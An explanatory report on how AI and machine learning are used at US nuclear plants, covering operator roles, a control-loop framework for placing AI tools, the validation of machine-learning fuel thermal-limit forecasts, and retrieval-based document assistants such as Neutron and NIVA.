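# AI analytics and operator decisions in nuclear power plant control rooms

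## Who decides in a nuclear control room, and where analytics can enter

A licensed crew monitors and operates a nuclear power plant's reactor and main systems from the main control room. Nuclear utilities now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly outside that room, where engineers and planners use it to lay out fuel, search plant records and watch equipment for early signs of failure. The crew still makes the decisions. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, placed all current use of AI at nuclear plants outside safety-related functions. But an engineer's calculation can still end up on a control room panel or in the plan an operator is following.

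### What the plant does by itself

A power reactor produces heat to make steam. Uranium nuclei in the fuel split, giving off heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other nuclei. Pumps drive water through the reactor core to carry the heat away. In a boiling water reactor, that water turns to steam in the reactor vessel and goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, it stays liquid under high pressure and heats a separate circuit of water, which makes the steam. In both designs, the steam spins a turbine and generator, then condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to be heated again. These pumps are ordinary industrial machines well away from the fuel, but if one fails, less water returns to take up the heat, and the reactor has to produce less of it.

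Control rods absorb neutrons, so power falls as they go in. Inserting them all rapidly stops the chain reaction; operators call this a reactor trip, or scram. Operators still have work to do after a trip, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and that heat has to be removed.

The plant can trip without operator action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the trip system to start the rods automatically so that the fuel stays within its design limits. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the sequence in one common design. When a measured quantity crosses its setpoint, a switching device changes state and actuates relays in two parallel trains of logic. Each train sends the trip signal if enough of its relays have actuated. The requirement is often two channels out of four, the arrangement that inspectors study in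 NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), so one broken sensor can neither trip the plant nor keep it from tripping. *RPS/SSPS*, a set of unofficial notes on the Salem plant's licensing documents, puts the high-power trip at no more than 109% of rated power.

For worse faults, such as a broken coolant pipe, shutting down the chain reaction is not enough. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which covers a newer pressurised water design, describes a trip paired with automatic safety equipment that protects the core and the containment building. The automatic response also handles more routine faults. In one event in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 04, 2024* (2024), a main feedwater pump lost suction, the turbine tripped, and the reactor tripped as a result, without anyone having to make a decision.

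The system leaves the crew nearly every decision short of that point, including what power to run at, whether a noisy pump can wait until the weekend, and how to keep the fuel cool after a trip. Crews are also instructed to act before the automatic system has to, but they sometimes don't. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grand Gulf* describes a case at a boiling water reactor in Mississippi where power swung between 63% and 76% as the turbine valves over-corrected. The plant's procedures called for a prompt shutdown once swings reached 10%. The operators did not realise that the swings had passed that mark, and a monitoring system tripped the reactor. Failures like this, where operators have a rule but don't notice that it applies, make people want better analytics.

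The numbers in that story need careful reading because several kinds of threshold lie between normal operation and damage. An operating limit is a value that a plant quantity must not pass during operation. Engineers set it so that the safety analysis, the calculations showing that the plant can withstand specified faults, stays valid. A plant just over a limit is usually far from damage, but it is outside the conditions assumed in the analysis. The safety margin is the distance between the plant quantity and the value at which damage or loss of function is expected. A trip setpoint lies somewhere between the two.

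Reactor power is the simplest example. The licence sets a maximum thermal power, and plants typically run right at it, so small natural fluctuations briefly push power above the limit. Under the guidelines in NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013), a text for training the agency's inspectors, operators may never raise power above the limit on purpose. They must also act in time to keep the two-hour average from exceeding it, so someone has to watch the average.

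### The crew and its procedures

The same manual describes a typical crew. Each unit usually has two reactor operators, who work the controls. One is the operator at the controls, who watches the panels, makes routine adjustments and may not leave the area until another operator takes over. The second does the tests and most of the alarm follow-up so the first can keep watching. The unit supervisor, a senior reactor operator, directs them both. The shift manager, also a senior reactor operator, supervises the unit supervisor, is responsible for the whole plant and declares any emergency. Non-licensed operators walk the plant, run equipment outside the control room and report back.

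The shift technical advisor has engineering expertise in reactor physics and heat, gives the crew an independent assessment when something abnormal happens, and need not hold a licence. The NRC created the post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Task I.A* lists as background the heavy demands that complex transients (fast changes in plant conditions) place on operators. According to NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a set of training slides, the advisor is within ten minutes of the control room. It seems fair to call the advisor the industry's original advisory system, though a human one. The crew can question the advisor, who can also ask them what they are seeing.

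According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*, about 3,600 people hold active licences at US power reactors, and the rules reserve the controls for them. Most of what they do follows written procedures. Each alarm has a response procedure that gives its setpoint, its likely causes and the actions to take, and other procedures cover abnormal and emergency conditions. By design, an operator who believes reactor safety is in jeopardy does not need permission to trip the reactor and is expected to do so at once.

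### A pump starts to vibrate

One example is a feedwater pump with a worn bearing. Florida Power Corporation's *ICS Annunciator Response* (1998) is the alarm procedure for such a pump at Crystal River 3, a pressurised water reactor in Florida. Sensors measure vibration at the bearings. On the turbine that drives the pump, vibration above 2.4 mils (thousandths of an inch) counts as "alert" and above 3.5 as "danger"; for the pump's own bearings, the thresholds are 5.0 and 5.7.

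When an unexpected alarm sounds a horn and flashes a tile, the operator silences the horn and tells the unit supervisor, who repeats the message back for the operator to confirm. The operator takes any immediate action, checks that no second alarm came in after the first, acknowledges the alarm and opens the procedure. The next step is to find out whether the alarm is true. At Crystal River, someone had to go and check in person, because the confirming display was in an instrument laboratory and the other listed confirmation was that a person at the pump could feel it shaking.

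If the alarm is real, the procedure prescribes surprisingly little. At "alert", the operator contacts engineering for recommendations on continuing to run the pump. At "danger", the crew should consider reducing flow through the pump until the alarm clears. The crew turns to a separate procedure for a plant runback, a rapid reduction in power, only if the pump trips with the reactor above 55% power.

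The NRC manual describes a different process for cases that fall short of any procedural threshold for action. A team from operations and engineering weighs the risks and writes a plan. The plan sets extra monitoring and interim action levels, which are new thresholds below the one in the procedure, and states what the crew will do at each. Operations or plant management approves the plan, and the crew carries it out. This process matters for AI because it is an ordinary, approved way for an engineer's analysis to become a number that an operator acts on.

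Something like this probably happened at Fermi 2, a boiling water reactor in Michigan. *Fermi 2 operating at reduced power* (Henry, 2018) reports that the plant was climbing back to full power in May 2018 when a pump began to vibrate unexpectedly. Operators held the reactor at 90% or less for a few days, then inserted control rods by hand to bring it down to 63%, a level the utility thought reasonable for making repairs.

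Under typical US rules for moving control rods, the unit supervisor approves the change, a second licensed operator checks each manipulation, and a senior reactor operator directly oversees the work. The crew changes power by one method at a time and watches the neutron instruments throughout.

NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 21, 2019* (2019) describes an event in which vibration on a reactor coolant pump, one of the large pumps that drive water through the core, passed the trip criterion in the alarm procedure while the unit was at full power. The crew shut the reactor down by hand, as the people who wrote the procedure had decided in advance. At Fermi, by contrast, somebody had to exercise judgement over days, with advice. An analytic tool has the most room to make a difference in that kind of decision.

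### Machine learning and language models

What a tool could add depends on the technology. Machine learning covers software that improves at a task by learning from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In plants it has mostly meant what Dudenhoeffer (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, calls predictive models, which look for patterns in historical and live data. For the vibrating pump, such a model would learn from past readings what vibration to expect at a given speed and flow, and would output a number or a flag.

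A large language model learns from huge quantities of text and generates new text in response to a request. It might find old work orders on the same pump and summarise what fixed it. Language models are a kind of machine learning, but people in the nuclear industry tend to treat the two as separate, and this report does the same because the distinction is useful.

Andreas Bye, a researcher at Norway's Halden project, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear plants, thinks machine-learning algorithms and language models need different regulatory constraints. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), he argues that engineers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like other software. But a language model can hallucinate, meaning it produces fluent but false statements. Bye contrasts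 a tool that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which he says requires failure rates of around one in a million.

The conclusion seems right, though repeatability is perhaps not the best reason for it. A conventional model can be wrong in the same way every time, and developers can configure a language model to repeat itself fairly closely. The more important difference is probably how much there is to test, since a vibration model turns a few dozen signals into one number, while a language model takes in any question and can answer with any sentence. The 94% figure also applies to single answers, whereas the one-in-a-million figure applies to a control function. A tool that is right 94% of the time may be good enough, but only if a person reliably catches its wrong answers.

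### Bye's control loop

Bye's main proposal is to establish where a tool sits relative to the control loop before judging how good it is. He defines the loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and he counts the human operators as part of it. He then describes the loop from the inside out.

The innermost layer is process automation, in which simple controllers hold a tank at its level by measuring it and adjusting a valve. Bye cites a machine-learning controller from the chemical industry that took over a tank for which a classic controller would not work, and that performed perfectly once trained. To consider whether a nuclear plant could use one, he starts from the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For the first two, he argues that if designers restrict what the controller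 can read and change, they can test it for that one job. For the third, he relies on separate safety systems to limit the damage if the controller fails.

Those systems form the next layer, the safety loop, which shuts the plant down in an emergency. Engineers have traditionally secured it with diverse equipment, analog backups and mathematical proof of the logic. The industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital equipment in this layer, and Bye judges it not ready for AI. He sees one possible exception, an architecture that includes AI but rests its safety claim entirely on conventional systems running in parallel, so that the AI itself would not need to be safe.

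The full loop adds the crew. AI could help them by filtering the many alarms that follow a disturbance, suggesting a diagnosis, or assisting with procedures. A system that gives operators this kind of information or recommendation but cannot act on the plant is an advisory system. Bye also draws a path that bypasses the control room, for an autonomous plant. He can imagine this being acceptable for a reactor on a satellite or the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people. For normal industrial plants, he expects regulators to keep requiring some human oversight, and he asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

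Offline analytics covers functions such as maintenance, design and the review of operating experience. Engineers and planners do this work outside the control loop, with time to check it. Neural-network methods have a long history in this work. The Halden project began using "neuro-fuzzy" systems in the 1990s to validate signals and instrument calibration, and Bye remarks that people would now call them machine learning.

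Bye treats offline work more leniently because the user is different and has more time. In maintenance, the user is often a system engineer, who isn't responsible for watching the plant minute by minute and can examine a result before anyone acts on it. In the control room, the user is an operator controlling the plant online. The same algorithm, with the same error rate, can therefore be acceptable in maintenance but not in the control room.

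Bye acknowledges that this boundary is not absolute. A maintenance mistake can leave a hidden fault that shows up only when the crew needs the equipment. A search tool that engineers use to study past events could later feed an advisory system for operators. It could also serve an "expert centre" whose staff adjust the process remotely, in which case he would have the same concerns about it as about tools inside the loop.

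A user's role doesn't always determine how much time they have, which the scheme doesn't quite show. The Fermi crew were licensed operators at the controls of a running reactor, and they had days. An engineer who takes a call about an "alert" alarm at three in the morning is formally outside the loop but may have only minutes. The interim action levels are even harder to place, because engineers derive them offline without time pressure and an operator then applies them online, perhaps without knowing that a model was involved. Of Bye's two tests, time to check seems more fundamental, provided that somebody uses that time to check.

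### When informing becomes deciding

Bye takes his account of the degrees of autonomy from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). A level of automation is how much of a task a machine does rather than a person. Parasuraman and colleagues divided tasks into four stages, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and fully manual at another.

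The vibrating pump will do for all four:

- **Acquiring information.** A sensor on the bearing reports to an alarm tile, and nobody has to go and feel the pump to learn that it is shaking.
- **Analysing it.** Software compares the vibration with what it should be at the present speed and flow, and projects when it will reach "danger".
- **Choosing an action.** A computerised procedure recommends a reduction to a particular power level.
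- **Carrying it out.** Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* describes a feedwater control system that would lower reactor power automatically after a pump trip.

The automatic reactor trip automates all four stages for a short list of quantities with fixed setpoints. Most AI now offered to plants automates much of the first two stages and none of the last, so its supporters can accurately say that it only informs and the operator decides.

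Analysis and choice are hard to separate in a control room. At Crystal River, the word "danger" was the result of a crude analysis, and it came with an instruction to consider reducing flow. A tool that puts one diagnosis at the top of a list doesn't choose an action, but it strongly influences which procedure the crew will open. A tool that gives no alert also influences the crew if they have come to expect one. Parasuraman and colleagues argued more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking automation bias.

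A tool that only informs operators can still shape their decisions, even if its software cannot move a control rod. To judge its influence, one would want to know whether the crew would have acted differently without it, and whether they had the time and independent evidence to find out when it was wrong.

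## Predicting fuel thermal limits in boiling water reactors

A boiling water reactor shuts down to refuel about every two years. Months before each shutdown, engineers decide how much fresh fuel to buy and where in the core to put it. To do that, they have to predict how close the hottest fuel will come to its operating limits during the next cycle, the period between two refuellings. These predictions are often off by several per cent, so engineers leave an extra design margin between the predicted values and the limits, which costs money.

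Blue Wave AI Labs, a company in West Lafayette, Indiana, sells machine-learning models that predict how far off thermal limit predictions will be. The US government funded some of the work. The Department of Energy's project abstract, *Application of Machine Learning for Enhanced Diagnostic and Prognostic Capabilities* (2019), lists two national laboratories and Exelon Generation, which later became Constellation, among the collaborators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Constellation agreed in February 2022 to use Blue Wave's products in fuel planning for all its boiling water reactors. This is offline analytics in Bye's sense, and the engineers who use it have months to check a result.

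### Three limits that protect the cladding

A fuel rod consists of uranium pellets inside a metal tube, the cladding, which keeps radioactive material out of the water. *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence* (Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor, 2026) describes three thermal limits that protect the cladding in a boiling water reactor.

The first limit is on the linear heat generation rate, the heat that a given length of rod produces. If it is too high, the fuel pellets swell and strain the cladding, the tube around them. The second limit is on the critical power ratio. Water normally boils at the rod's surface in small bubbles, which carry heat away efficiently. Above a certain power, boiling no longer cools the rod effectively and the cladding temperature jumps. The critical power ratio is that power divided by the fuel bundle's actual power, so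 it has to stay above its limit, while the other two quantities have to stay below theirs. The third limit is on the average heat rate across all the rods in one horizontal slice of a bundle. It matters mainly in an accident that drains the core, when the fuel must keep its shape so that water can still reach it.

Tunga and colleagues deal only with the first limit, which plants track with a ratio called the maximum fraction of limiting power density (MFLPD). The monitoring software splits the core into small blocks, or nodes, and divides the highest actual linear heat rate in each node by the limit that applies there. Operators and engineers watch the largest of these ratios in the core. A value of 1.00 means that some fuel is exactly at its limit.

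### Offline and online values

At the design stage, engineers have only a core simulator, software that calculates power, water flow and boiling throughout the core. Its results are called offline values because they don't use measurements from the core.

Once the reactor is running, detectors in the core measure the neutron flux. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (Tunga, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement in a large core as 172 detectors, four on each of 43 vertical strings. Each detector is a small gas-filled chamber with a uranium coating. Neutrons split some of the uranium, and the fragments ionise the gas and produce a current. The uranium is slowly used up and the detector loses sensitivity, so the plant periodically runs a travelling probe up tubes beside the strings and recalibrates the fixed detectors against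 it. *Machine Learning Enhancement of BWR Neutron Flux Measurement and Calibration* (Gruenwald, 2022) gives the interval as about two months.

The core monitoring system uses the detector readings to correct the simulator's power in each node. The results are called online values, and the difference between the offline and online values is the thermal limit bias. This bias can be large. Gruenwald reports that in some locations the simulator's results and the detector readings differed by up to 15% for extended periods.

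The bias changes during a cycle, and changes unpredictably from one cycle to the next, so engineers can't simply subtract it as they could a constant bias. According to Tunga and colleagues, plants have responded by designing well below the limit. That margin may still be too small if the online values turn out high, and if they turn out low, the plant has bought fuel it didn't need.

Online values are also estimates, since most of the fuel has no detector next to it. Blue Wave acknowledges in its slides, *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2023), that the simulator's uncertainty is comparable to the instruments'. A model trained to match online values therefore also learns their errors.

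### How the network works

The network takes two three-dimensional arrays from the simulator, one of offline MFLPD values and one of offline power, each with one value per node. It outputs a corrected MFLPD array of the same shape. The developers chose this combination of inputs because it performed best of those they tried.

It is a convolutional network, a type developed mainly for images. Small filters slide across the arrays and respond to local patterns, such as a hot bundle next to an inserted control rod. One block of filters processes each input, and the network joins the two results. A seven-layer encoder then condenses them in three stages. At each stage, it halves the array's dimensions by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, and it records where that value was. A seven-layer decoder uses the recorded positions to restore the array to full size.

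Training adjusts the filters to minimise the mean squared difference between the corrected and online values across the whole core. This standard measure doesn't quite fit the plant's needs, because it penalises low and high forecasts equally, although only a low forecast leads the plant to reach a limit unexpectedly.

A network trained this way may also underestimate the maximum, because it tends to predict the average of the plausible values at each node, and the largest of several averages is generally lower than the average of the largest values. Suppose two nodes are each equally likely to end up at 0.90 or 0.94, independently. The best prediction for each is 0.92, so the predicted maximum is 0.92. But at least one of them will reach 0.94 three times out of four, so the true maximum averages 0.93. The effect may be small in practice, but Tunga and colleagues' averages don't show whether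 it is, because they report the size of the errors in their limiting values without the sign.

### Results on five cycles

The data cover 11 fuel cycles from what Tunga and colleagues describe as one large operating reactor. They ran five experiments. In each, they set aside one of the five latest cycles, trained the network on the rest, and compared its output with the online values from the cycle it had not seen. These are the errors in the limiting value, the single highest MFLPD in the core:

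| Test cycle | Mean error, offline | Mean error, model | Largest error, offline | Largest error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| C | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.034 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.040 |

The model cut the mean error by 72% on average and the largest error by 52%. It did better than the simulator on every cycle and every measure. The reduction in the largest error matters more for planning, because engineers have to leave enough margin for weeks with large errors as well as typical ones.

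The improvement is large enough that it is hard to dismiss as luck. But everyone who wrote the paper works for the company that sells the product, and the test is easier than real use. A planner preparing for a cycle has data only from earlier cycles, but when these experiments tested an older cycle, the training data included later cycles.

Blue Wave's 2023 slides give an example of this. Their results for a cycle labelled S1C17 match those for Cycle A to the decimal, so it is probably the same cycle. The training list includes the next three cycles in that series, S1C18 to S1C20, and four from a second series, S2, which may be a sister unit. It also includes S1C17 itself, probably by mistake, since Tunga and colleagues state that they removed each test cycle. Two of the listed cycles were the first in their series with GNF3, a newer fuel design.

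In their detector paper, Tunga and colleagues warn that this kind of model may perform significantly worse when conditions differ from those in the training data, such as when a plant uses a new fuel design. A harder test would be to predict a plant's first cycle with GNF3 fuel using only data from cycles without it. Blue Wave doesn't seem to have published such a test.

Cycle E is the best evidence against this worry. It was still running when the team did the experiments, so the training data can't have included a later cycle of the same unit. The mean error for Cycle E fell by 82%, the best result of the five. But the data cover only part of the cycle, and the largest errors could have come later.

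Tunga and colleagues also don't specify where the offline inputs came from. The inputs could be from the plan as it stood before the cycle, or from a simulator run that used the control rod positions the plant actually adopted. If they were based on actual positions, a real forecast would have a further source of error, because plants rarely run exactly to plan.

The obvious remedy is a prospective test, in which someone records a forecast before startup and compares it with the online values when the cycle ends. Tunga and colleagues state that a variant of the model is in commercial use, so Constellation has probably accumulated such comparisons, but none appears to be public. There also appears to be no public test by people independent of Blue Wave and its customers. An American Nuclear Society (2025) conference programme lists a paper on thermal limit bias by Constellation and Blue Wave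 staff. A second American Nuclear Society (2025) programme lists a paper by Blue Wave staff alone that extends the method to several reactors.

Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency honoured Blue Wave, Constellation and a second utility, Southern Nuclear, for the tool. The article also gives an average bias below 0.75% for "key metrics", which is better than the model achieved on any of the five published cycles. A newer version may have improved, or the metrics may be different.

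### Moisture carryover

Blue Wave and Constellation have also worked on predicting moisture carryover, where the danger of leaving familiar conditions is easier to see. Steam leaves a boiling water reactor's core mixed with water. Separators and dryers inside the vessel remove nearly all of the water, and the droplets that remain in the steam are the moisture carryover. They wear the turbine blades and carry radioactive material to equipment that people have to work on. The amount of carryover depends partly on how engineers arrange the fuel, so they would like to predict it before they load the core.

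Argonne National Laboratory's *BWR Moisture Carryover* reports that higher power levels and new ways of loading the core had increased moisture carryover in ways that standard engineering models did not predict well. Wang, Longman and colleagues (2019) turned to machine learning and data from operating plants. As Wang (2023) explains in *Data-Driven Control in the Existing Fleet*, each measurement is associated with more than 7,000 core variables, far too many for a small data set, so the team used engineering knowledge to narrow them down. Carryover rises when the steam entering the separators is wetter and when the coolant flow is too low or too high, so the team built its inputs around steam quality and flow. They trained a simple single-layer network on five cycles and tested it by predicting a sixth.

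Wang reports that a plant was using the model to improve performance. He also warns that "extrapolation is unreliable" and that even interpolation needs enough data nearby. This is a problem because the new loading patterns and higher power that caused the trouble with carryover may fall outside the model's data.

Constellation seems to want an understanding of carryover that data alone can't provide. GAIN's *Investigating Moisture Carryover Behavior on Current and Power Uprate Operation*, an abstract from a federal programme that pairs companies with national laboratories, describes a fiscal year 2026 award under which Constellation will work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on detailed physical simulations of carryover. According to the abstract, plants currently manage the problem with conservative fuel loading, which raises costs "without addressing the underlying physics". The award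 doesn't mean that the machine-learning model failed, but a company planning to raise reactor power wants to know why carryover increases, and patterns from past cycles are of little help in predicting it at a power level the plant has never run at.

Wang also suggests putting the model in a feedback loop so that a plant could operate automatically on its predictions. That would move a planning tool into Bye's control loop, where people would not have months to notice that the model was extrapolating.

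### What a smaller error is worth

Take an MFLPD limit of 1.00 and a planner who wants to cover the worst error in the five test cycles. For the simulator alone that was 0.092, so the planner has to design to 0.908. With the model it was 0.045, and the planner can design to 0.955. The hottest point in the planned core can then produce about 5% more heat than before. (Real plants set administrative limits of their own and can vary the margin over the cycle, so the actual numbers will differ.)

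The planner gains more freedom to distribute power across the core, though the licence still fixes the reactor's total power. A design that must keep power very low at every hot spot needs more fresh bundles or fuel with a higher share of uranium-235. With more room below the limits, the planner can get the same energy from less fuel.

Covering the worst error from five cycles doesn't guarantee covering the next cycle's, with or without the model. If every cycle's worst error came from the same distribution, the sixth would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding the previous five. A new fuel design may change that distribution, and past cycles can't show by how much.

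The planner could instead leave the design at 0.908 and use the better forecast to avoid surprises. Tunga and colleagues write that a large bias can cause surprises such as unplanned rod movements and power reductions. Advocates tend to promise both fuel savings and fewer surprises. A plant can have some of each, but any margin it uses to save fuel is no longer available to prevent surprises. Moving the design all the way to 0.955 saves the most fuel but returns the plant to roughly the old risk of running out of margin.

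The published savings figures are all company estimates, they don't agree, and nobody has published the accounts behind them. The American Public Power Association cites Blue Wave's estimate that its tools together had saved Constellation more than $1.6 million per reactor each year. It gives the projected savings for all 32 US boiling water reactors as up to $80 million a year in one place and nearly $80 million over three years in another. The Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024) gives only the three-year figure and describes Constellation's savings as expected. At $1.6 million each, 32 reactors would save about $51 million a year. If Blue Wave added the reactors steadily over three years, the total would be about $77 million, so the three-year figure is probably the right one. A later Blue Wave AI Labs press release, *AI Accelerates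 Nuclear Industry Resurgence, Sparks 2nd Major Innovation Award*, claims savings of tens of millions of dollars annually.

### How a wrong forecast reaches the crew

A forecast that is too high wastes fuel, and the crew never notices. If the forecast is too low, the error appears months later, when the online MFLPD rises above the planned value. The plant's reactor engineers, who advise the crew on managing the core, then have to regain margin to the limit. They can recommend a different rod pattern, lower power, or inserting a control rod a short way to shift power away from the hot spot, though inserting the rod may prevent the reactor from reaching full power. Licensed operators carry out the change, with the approvals and second checks that any rod movement requires.

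So a planning error creates extra work for operators and leaves them less time. Moving rods at power also carries some risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem*, a crew has two hours to correct a violation of the critical power limit. If it can't, it must bring power below 25% within the next four hours.

The wrong forecast doesn't hide the problem, however, because the core monitoring system calculates the online value from present conditions and detector readings, without using the forecast. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewing a newer boiling water design, wrote that these monitoring methods determine the margins to the limits and use instrument readings to correct predictions. The staff had already reviewed most of the methods for operating reactors. As long as the online check works and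 the crew acts on it, a bad forecast costs money and causes trouble but doesn't let the fuel stay over its limit.

### When the model disagrees with the detectors

That protection depends on the detectors, and Blue Wave also sells tools that check them. Tunga and colleagues describe two in the detector paper. The first estimates a detector's reading from the other detectors, mostly by using the core's symmetry, with an average error of 1.1%. During training, the team randomly set some inputs to zero so that the network would still work with detectors out of service. The second uses only values planners can know in advance, and had an average error of 3.0%. Its typical error was a little over a third of the simulator's. The team tested it on cycle 22 after training it on data that included cycle 23. They acknowledge that a future cycle would have been a better test, but cycle 23 held more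 than 80% of their data.

Blue Wave's 2023 slides include an example of how such tools can affect a running plant. The online MFLPD had climbed to 0.975, and the plant expected to reach its limit within two weeks. Blue Wave's model had forecast about 0.92. Operators suspected bad detectors but couldn't quickly confirm it. Blue Wave ranked all the detectors by how suspect they were and identified seven with problems. Bypassing those seven, so that the monitoring system ignored their readings, lowered the value to 0.955. Blue Wave then suggested recalibrating with the travelling probe. After the recalibration, the online value was 0.92.

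This is probably the event that the Department of Energy says happened at Constellation's Limerick 2 reactor in 2023. According to the department, the plant took suspect sensors offline and kept running within its licence, and the next calibration confirmed that the sensors had been giving incorrect readings.

The forecast was right, and it may have spared the plant a needless power reduction. But the case also affects the safety argument, because online monitoring is no longer a fully independent check on a model's forecasts if a plant bypasses detectors on that model's advice. The probe was still an independent check, since it measured the neutrons directly. However, the plant bypassed the detectors before the probe measurement, and for a time it relied on an online value that the vendor's analysis had helped to lower.

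The probe's results also depend on software that lines up each trace with the fuel. Gruenwald reports that the fuel vendor's software sometimes shifts a trace much too far, which distorts the calculated limits. Blue Wave's own alignment method produced fewer extreme shifts across 645 traces, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the shifts were correct.

When the monitor reads higher than the forecast, the plant faces a power reduction and has a strong reason to look for a faulty detector. There is less urgency to investigate a lower reading, because the plant seems to have margin to spare, but a detector that has drifted low could hide a real hot spot. Blue Wave's tools could flag that case equally well if the plant ran them routinely and followed up unwelcome results as quickly as welcome ones.

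### Arguments over spending the margin

Blue Wave titles one of its slides "Excessive margin is overspending". On this view, design margin is separate from the safety margin that protects the fuel. It exists because the simulator is inaccurate, so a plant with a better forecast needs less design margin. The operating limit stays the same, and the crew still watches the online value. Better forecasts could also improve safety slightly, since crews would make fewer unplanned changes to the core.

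Design margin also covers errors that nobody has thought of, which is the first argument against reducing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a related argument about an older dispute that didn't involve AI. In 2006, the industry asked the NRC to reinterpret the rules so that boiling water reactors could momentarily violate a safety limit, and the agency refused the following year. The group said of relying on uncertain protection that "maybe, maybe not is not prudent risk management". Someone who shares that view would expect a company to use any margin that looks unneeded, and would point out that operators, rather than the planners who save the fuel, have to move the rods when the forecast is wrong.

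The supporters have the better argument for a plant that keeps the same fuel and power level, where past cycles are a reasonable guide and independent monitoring catches forecast errors. Their argument is much weaker for the first cycle with a new fuel design or after a power increase. In those cases the old margin is still needed, at least until the plant has compared a few forecasts with what the core actually did. These conclusions apply only to the margin that planners leave below a fixed operating limit. Using real-time AI to justify running closer to the limits themselves is a separate proposal that would need much stronger evidence.

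## Document assistants at Diablo Canyon and across the US fleet

US nuclear plants first used generative AI, software that writes new text on request, to help with paperwork. Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, has more than 9,000 procedures and about 2 billion pages of records. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had planned to close the plant by 2025, and staff had begun to leave. In 2022 the state extended the plant's life to 2030, and the remaining staff had to assemble a licence renewal application of about 3,000 pages. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, PG&E vice president Maureen Zawalick estimates that staff spent around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents.

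Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (November 2024) reported that the utility was installing Neutron Enterprise, a search tool made by Atomic Canyon, a local start-up. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*, the tool runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, with no cloud access, so internal documents stay on site. The first users could search only public regulatory records. PG&E planned to add the plant's own documents, with written summaries, in 2025. Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026) reports that the wider rollout began in July 2025 and reached all 1,300 workers by the autumn.

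PG&E's main evidence of a benefit comes from an investigation into one faulty valve. Zawalick told Business Insider that a team of 12 would typically have needed about 180 days to gather the documents, and that with Neutron the same team could do it in 40. This comparison is an estimate, and the two figures may not cover the same work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's account gives 181 working days as the length of the whole investigation, which presumably involved more than gathering documents. The actual saving could be much smaller, though still worthwhile.

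### From one plant to the fleet

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which is open to the whole US fleet. According to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plants share operating experience, sponsored the project; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed it; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, contributed technical work.

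World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants, which plants tried for six months before the launch. One answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches the industry's accounts of past events and faults, known as operating experience. Neutron does similar work inside a single plant, using that plant's procedures and maintenance history.

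Uptake seems to have been quick. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article reporting that AI tools were offered at nearly all 94 US reactors this year and accepted at most of them. That count isn't limited to NIVA, and it doesn't show how often the tools are used. The consultancy ScottMadden writes that nuclear AI activity is widespread but "measurable operating value is still emerging".

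### How a question about a pump gets an answer

Both products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Without retrieval, the model would answer only from patterns it learned in training, and its training data won't have included a plant's private maintenance records.

Suppose an engineer is dealing with the feedwater pump whose bearing has started to vibrate, and types: "Vibration is rising on the turbine bearing of feedwater pump B. Has this happened before, and what did we do?" A typical system handles the question like this:

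1. Long before anyone asks, software converts scanned pages to text and cuts the text into passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors, so "high vibration at outboard bearing" should end up close to "pump shaking at coupling end".
3. The same model converts the question into a vector. The software compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *d*, often by cosine similarity, (*q*·*d*)/(|*q*||*d*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.
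4. The software picks the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten out of millions, and places them in the language model's input with the question.
5. The language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

Atomic Canyon trained its own embedding models, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages of NRC records because the commercial models it tried handled nuclear jargon poorly. Its head of engineering, Richard Klafter, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the company built the retrieval model first because "the wrong content causes LLMs to hallucinate". That seems the right priority, though the wrong content can also lead to a misleading answer even when the LLM reports its sources accurately.

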